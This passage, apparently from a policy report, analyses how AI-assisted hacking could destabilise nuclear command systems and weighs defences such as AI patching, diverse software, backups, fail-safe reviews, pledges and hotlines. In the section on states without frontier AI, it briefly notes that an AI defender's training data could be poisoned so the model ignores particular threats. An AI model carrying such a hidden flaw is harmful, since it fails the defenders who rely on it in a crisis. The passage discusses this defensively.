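This evidence applies only loosely to a nuclear command system in a crisis. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research centre, criticises researchers who say cyber operations calm military crises for extrapolating from studies they did not design to test that. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) makes the same criticism. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) suggests that optimists and pessimists are each partly right, since the effect of cyber operations depends on the geopolitical conditions. A public that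 is little troubled by stolen files in peacetime might react differently to an intruder in the missile-warning system during a war.

The people who handle nuclear warnings have also been careful. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, describes an American false alarm caused by a training tape and a Soviet one caused by a computer fault, which reported five incoming American missiles. In both cases, the people involved waited long enough to learn that the warning was false. This record is encouraging, but if they had launched, nobody would have been left to study the case. They could also check those warnings by waiting to see whether missiles arrived, and waiting doesn't provide the same check for a suspected cyber attack.

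Another reason for doubt is that nuclear states have always worried that their forces were vulnerable. Before it had tested a bomb, the United States was concerned that Japanese air defences might stop its atomic bombers. Blair wrote in 2017 that hackers were constantly attacking American nuclear networks. A government that has long assumed the worst will change its estimates less after an AI test. Suppose it used to think that an attack would cause a given fault 40% of the time and now thinks 50%. In the 1% example, the fault would then imply a 20% chance of attack instead of 17%. The danger is greater in a state that had trusted its isolated networks and suddenly stops trusting them.

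Concern about hackers can even lead a state to slow its procedures. Blair reports that after a security scare over submarine communications in the mid-1990s, the US Navy began requiring crews to confirm an unexpected launch order through a second source before accepting it. After the Wyoming outage, Barack Obama ordered investigators to keep looking for weaknesses, and they found some.

### Changes that states have already made

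Some states have moved towards faster launches, but the clearest cases began before AI could carry out whole attacks on networks. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law permits a preemptive nuclear strike if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming. Another clause calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. Neither clause mentions AI, and the law would make sense for a small state that feared only bombs and missiles. Still, Schneider thinks a small increase in worry about the vulnerability of its command system would be enough to make a state like North Korea strike first.

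China's new silos and warning sensors, described in the previous section, would allow it to launch on warning. That programme is also several years old, and China has more obvious reasons for it, including American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons. AI hacking might now give Beijing another reason to continue, but that is a guess.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems, and that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, predicts that AI will unavoidably spill over into nuclear forces and strategy. Both are mainly discussing states' own use of AI. A government might speed up its decisions because AI helps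 it process information quickly, because it fears a rival's AI hackers, or both, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, describe a slower process in the United States, where AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, although work continues on using it to protect the nuclear command system from hackers. They also note that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. That agreement would not stop either country from giving those humans less time to decide, and other governments might not know if it happened, because states keep most of their launch procedures secret.

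## What a threatened state and its rival can do

A state that fears a disarming strike can prepare to launch faster, repair its networks, design its forces so that a successful hack matters less, or seek reassurance from its rival, which has its own reasons not to frighten a nuclear power. It helps to compare these options by whether they make a disarming strike less likely to work and whether they give leaders more time to decide.

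### Finding the flaws first

An AI system that finds flaws for an attacker can find the same flaws for the defender. The defender also has the source code, the wiring diagrams and the machines, so it can build an accurate replica of its systems without spies. It can also change its network at any time, and a change may break an exploit that the attacker spent months preparing.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a two-year contest in which AI systems searched for software flaws and repaired them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one system found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code. Outside the laboratory, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a database program, in July 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers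 patched it before the attackers could use it.

How much a 61% repair rate would help depends on how many flaws the attacker knows of. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker must get into four separate channels and the defender has a 61% chance of repairing each flaw. If the attacker started with one flaw in each channel, it would still have a way into all four only 2% of the time. If it started with five in each, it would still have a way into all four 70% of the time. Raising the repair rate to 90% would cut that 70% to 3%, so a defender facing an attacker that knows of many flaws gains a great deal from fixing the last few.

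Military systems are often slow to patch. A faulty patch could crash a warning computer or delay a launch order, causing the same harm as an attack, so engineers test each change against every connected system. They may also have to repeat the safety certification, which often covers only one version of the software. If the system is old, its supplier may have stopped supporting it. Isolated networks cannot download updates, so someone has to carry them in, and each delivery gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the update.

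The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that defenders sometimes have only days to fix a flaw after it becomes public. A command system that needs six months to approve a patch may run for nearly all of that time with a publicly known flaw, although isolation limits who can reach it.

AI tools for defence face similar delays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the lack of standard quality checks makes these tools hard to adopt where reliability is essential, while attackers are not limited in this way. AI might therefore help a nuclear command more by speeding up patch testing than by finding more flaws.

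Repair makes a disarming strike less likely to work, but it doesn't necessarily discourage one, because a rival that didn't notice it had lost its foothold would still count on it. The defender could announce that it had replaced some equipment without saying which, so the rival would have to doubt all its footholds. The defender's leaders would gain time only if they trusted the repairs enough to stop planning for delays caused by a cyberattack.

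### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Scholars have argued for decades about whether hacking favours attackers or defenders. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn, who co-wrote the RAND study on AI and nuclear war, considers how AI might change nine arguments for each side and 48 other claims about cyber conflict. The paper lists 44 possible effects and concludes that no single answer covers them all. For instance, AI may help small organisations that cannot afford skilled defenders, but it may also help attackers exploit flaws that are hard to patch.

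Others expect attackers to gain more from AI than defenders will. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites recent work that takes this view. The paper argues that defenders look for flaws but struggle to predict how attackers would exploit them, and it proposes that defenders use AI to attack their own systems.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that in 23 of them, defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attackers gained a first foothold 28.3% of the time. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they also had to keep their systems running or block every intrusion. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests may be too few to reveal a difference. The two percentages are also hard to compare because patching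 a flaw and breaking into a machine are different tasks.

The attacker's usual advantage of needing to succeed only once is weaker in a disarming strike, for the reasons given earlier. But the arguments that defenders patch slowly and need reliable systems apply fully to nuclear commands.

### States without their own frontier AI

Woodward and Rogoyski treat the United States and China as the only producers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The other seven nuclear states depend on these two to varying degrees, and either can withdraw access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

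A state that relied on such a model to defend its networks might lose access to it in a crisis, when the state needed it most. The state would also have to send the model any code it wanted checked. If that code came from a nuclear command system, a foreign company, and perhaps its government, could learn some of what an attacker would need to know about the system.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, avoids both problems. No government can switch off a copy that another state already has, though China could restrict later versions. The best open models trail the best closed ones at hacking, but defenders may not need the best models. *Certifying Ghosts* cites a test in which a small model running on the defender's own machines matched a frontier model's defensive results and, in one complex scenario, detected the attacker ten times faster. A poorer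 nuclear state could afford such a model, although nobody has shown that it would work as well on a military network.

A downloaded model also carries risks. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that someone could poison an AI system's training data to make the system ignore particular threats, and that the owner might not notice until a crisis. Lohn adds that if many organisations rely on the same AI defender, one weakness in it could expose all of them. The repair itself would then have introduced a common-cause failure. A cautious state could run the model on a copy of its software, away from the live network, and have people and a second, unrelated model check each patch.

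### Designs that can lose a part

Repair tries to keep intruders out. A state can also arrange its forces so that an intruder who gets in achieves less.

| Design | Effect on a disarming strike | Effect on leaders' time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different software in each channel | One flaw no longer opens every channel | Small, unless leaders trust the channels more | Money, and more versions to patch |
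| Non-digital backups | Some orders get through without the network | Leaders can wait if the backup will survive | Speed, and regular practice |
| Separate nuclear and conventional networks | Fewer routes in, but a clearer target | Fewer misread attacks in a conventional war | Money and efficiency |
| Forces that can absorb an attack | A delay of minutes matters much less | Hours or days instead of minutes | Money, and looser control of distant crews |

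In the earlier example of four channels, removing the shared flaw cut the attacker's chance of success from about 90% to 66%. Buying from four suppliers may no longer be enough to remove such a flaw because, as Lohn points out, if a few AI systems write most software, programs from different companies may contain similar flaws. Developers can tell an AI system to vary its methods, but the buyer would have to check that the results differ.

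Lohn also worries that AI will replace manual controls and that people will forget how to use them. A backup therefore needs crews who practise with it, but it does not have to be fast. A method that takes an hour to deliver an order is too slow for launching on warning but may be adequate for retaliation from a submarine.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) recommends separating nuclear from conventional command systems where possible, but notes that complete separation would be expensive. The proposals from this American non-profit came out of talks between American and Russian experts. The report also recommends that both states define which systems are nuclear, conventional or both. Clear labels would help a rival avoid nuclear systems in a conventional war, but they would also help an attacker choose targets.

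Forces that don't have to launch quickly do best on both tests. In the earlier timetable, leaders who feared a ten-minute cyber delay had only 11 minutes to decide whether to launch their land-based missiles. If they have enough missiles on submarines at sea, a ten-minute delay makes almost no difference. But submarines are expensive, and Pakistan has none that carry nuclear missiles.

A state with missile submarines must also decide how tightly to control launches. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds strong evidence that the United States added coded locks to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. Such locks make an unauthorised launch harder, but if the crew must get the code from shore, hackers can prevent an authorised launch by blocking the message.

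AI could also give leaders time by recognising ordinary breakdowns. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) suggests using it to spot faulty sensors. Take the earlier example of an outage that implied a 20% chance of attack, and suppose an AI tool clears 90% of innocent faults but also 10% of attacks. If the tool clears the outage, the chance of attack falls to about 3%. If it doesn't, the chance rises to about 69%, so the tool would usually reassure leaders but sometimes badly alarm them.

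### Reviews, pledges and hotlines

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive check of a state's nuclear weapons and related systems for anything that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* stresses that a state can conduct one without negotiating with anyone. The United States completed a review in 1992 and another, which Congress required, in 2024. NTI has held workshops with experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. NTI (2026) describes continuing efforts to persuade other nuclear states to conduct their own reviews.

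In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear state to conduct a review that covers AI. These reviews could find weaknesses that hackers might use and give leaders better reasons to trust their systems. A rival could not check the results, which would probably be classified, as most of the 1992 US review still is, but the state conducting the review would still benefit.

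A pledge not to attack nuclear command systems would need more trust. In 2014, Richard Danzig of the Center for a New American Security proposed that the United States, China and Russia make such a pledge, according to Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018). NTI's 2023 proposals would also ban spying inside these systems. Iore (2025) wants a treaty, but says in *Attacking the Brain* that no formal agreement protects command systems now and that distrust makes a binding one impossible for the moment.

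NTI concedes that checking compliance with such a promise "may be very difficult, or even impossible". Satellite images can show how many silos a state has, but not whether it has hidden access to a rival's networks. A state that found an intrusion might not know who was responsible, and if it found none, it would not know whether its rival had kept the promise or hidden the intrusion well.

A pledge could still reduce false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 intrusions into a command system, 95 are for spying and 5 prepare an attack. If a pledge stopped 85 of the spying intrusions and none of the others, the target would have 10 harmless intrusions to misread instead of 95. But 5 of the remaining 15 would prepare an attack, so the chance that any intrusion it found did so would rise from 5% to 33%. An intrusion that broke the pledge would therefore be more alarming than an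 intrusion is today.

The rival can also restrain itself. NTI proposes that any cyber operation that might disrupt another state's nuclear deterrent should need approval from whoever can order nuclear use. This would make a state's hackers less likely to blunder into a nuclear system without their leaders' knowledge. Other states could not verify that a state was following the rule, and it would work only if AI agents stayed within the approved operation.

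Communication links are easier to check because both sides can test them. The United States and Russia have a "cyber hotline" and risk-reduction centres, but NTI warns that these might not survive a nuclear crisis. It wants secure links between leaders and contact within hours of a suspected cyber incident. Contact within hours could help after a state discovers an intruder, but it would be too slow once missiles seem to be on their way.

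In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed on a more ambitious plan, to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share missile-warning data around the clock. Disputes over taxes, legal liability and missile defence stalled it, and an attempt to revive it in 2009 also failed. NTI suggests a virtual centre that China could join. Such a centre could help leaders recognise a false warning if they believed the shared data.

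### What a promise of human control leaves out

In November 2024 the United States and China both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the two governments had put the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting, adding, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". He said checking it would require knowing how each country's military uses AI, which both countries keep secret.

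The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The nonbinding resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani report that every nuclear state opposed it or abstained, and that nobody has settled what counts as human control or oversight.

A promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions would not stop hacking, even if states fully complied. An attacker could still falsify the warning that a human decision-maker sees or block the order that person gives. A state could also use AI agents to break into its rival's command system without giving AI any control over its own weapons. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern, that keeping a human in the loop may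 be necessary but insufficient when technology can corrupt the information people rely on.

### Protection that shortens decisions

Some measures that make a disarming strike harder also make a mistaken war more likely. The clearest example is planning to launch on warning, which may save missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos but leaves leaders only minutes to work out whether a warning is real.

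Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false alarm reaches a state's leaders in 10% of years, and that they respond by launching mistakenly 1% of the time if they have 20 minutes to decide and 5% of the time if they have six. The shorter deadline raises the yearly chance of a mistaken launch from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the chance over 20 years from about 2% to nearly 10%. If a mistaken launch and a disarming strike would be equally disastrous, the shorter deadline is worth adopting only if it cuts the yearly chance of a disarming strike by more than 0.4 percentage points. If that chance is only 0.2% to begin with, the shorter deadline increases the overall risk even if it prevents every such strike.

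Threatening nuclear retaliation for a cyber attack might deter hackers, but it would also press leaders to decide quickly whether an outage was an attack and who was behind it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the United States and Russia to abandon such threats. It accepts a possible exception for severe attacks on nuclear command or warning systems, but a mistake would be most dangerous in those cases.

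A threatened state might also hack its rival's command system in return, hoping to deter an attack or learn of one in advance. Both states would then have footholds that they could lose at any moment, so each would have a reason to act before the other found its foothold.

A threatened state can raise its alert level without having to decide faster whether to launch. For example, it can protect its missiles by sending more submarines to sea. Its rival may mistake the departures for preparations to attack, so it helps to explain them over a communication link that both sides set up before the crisis.
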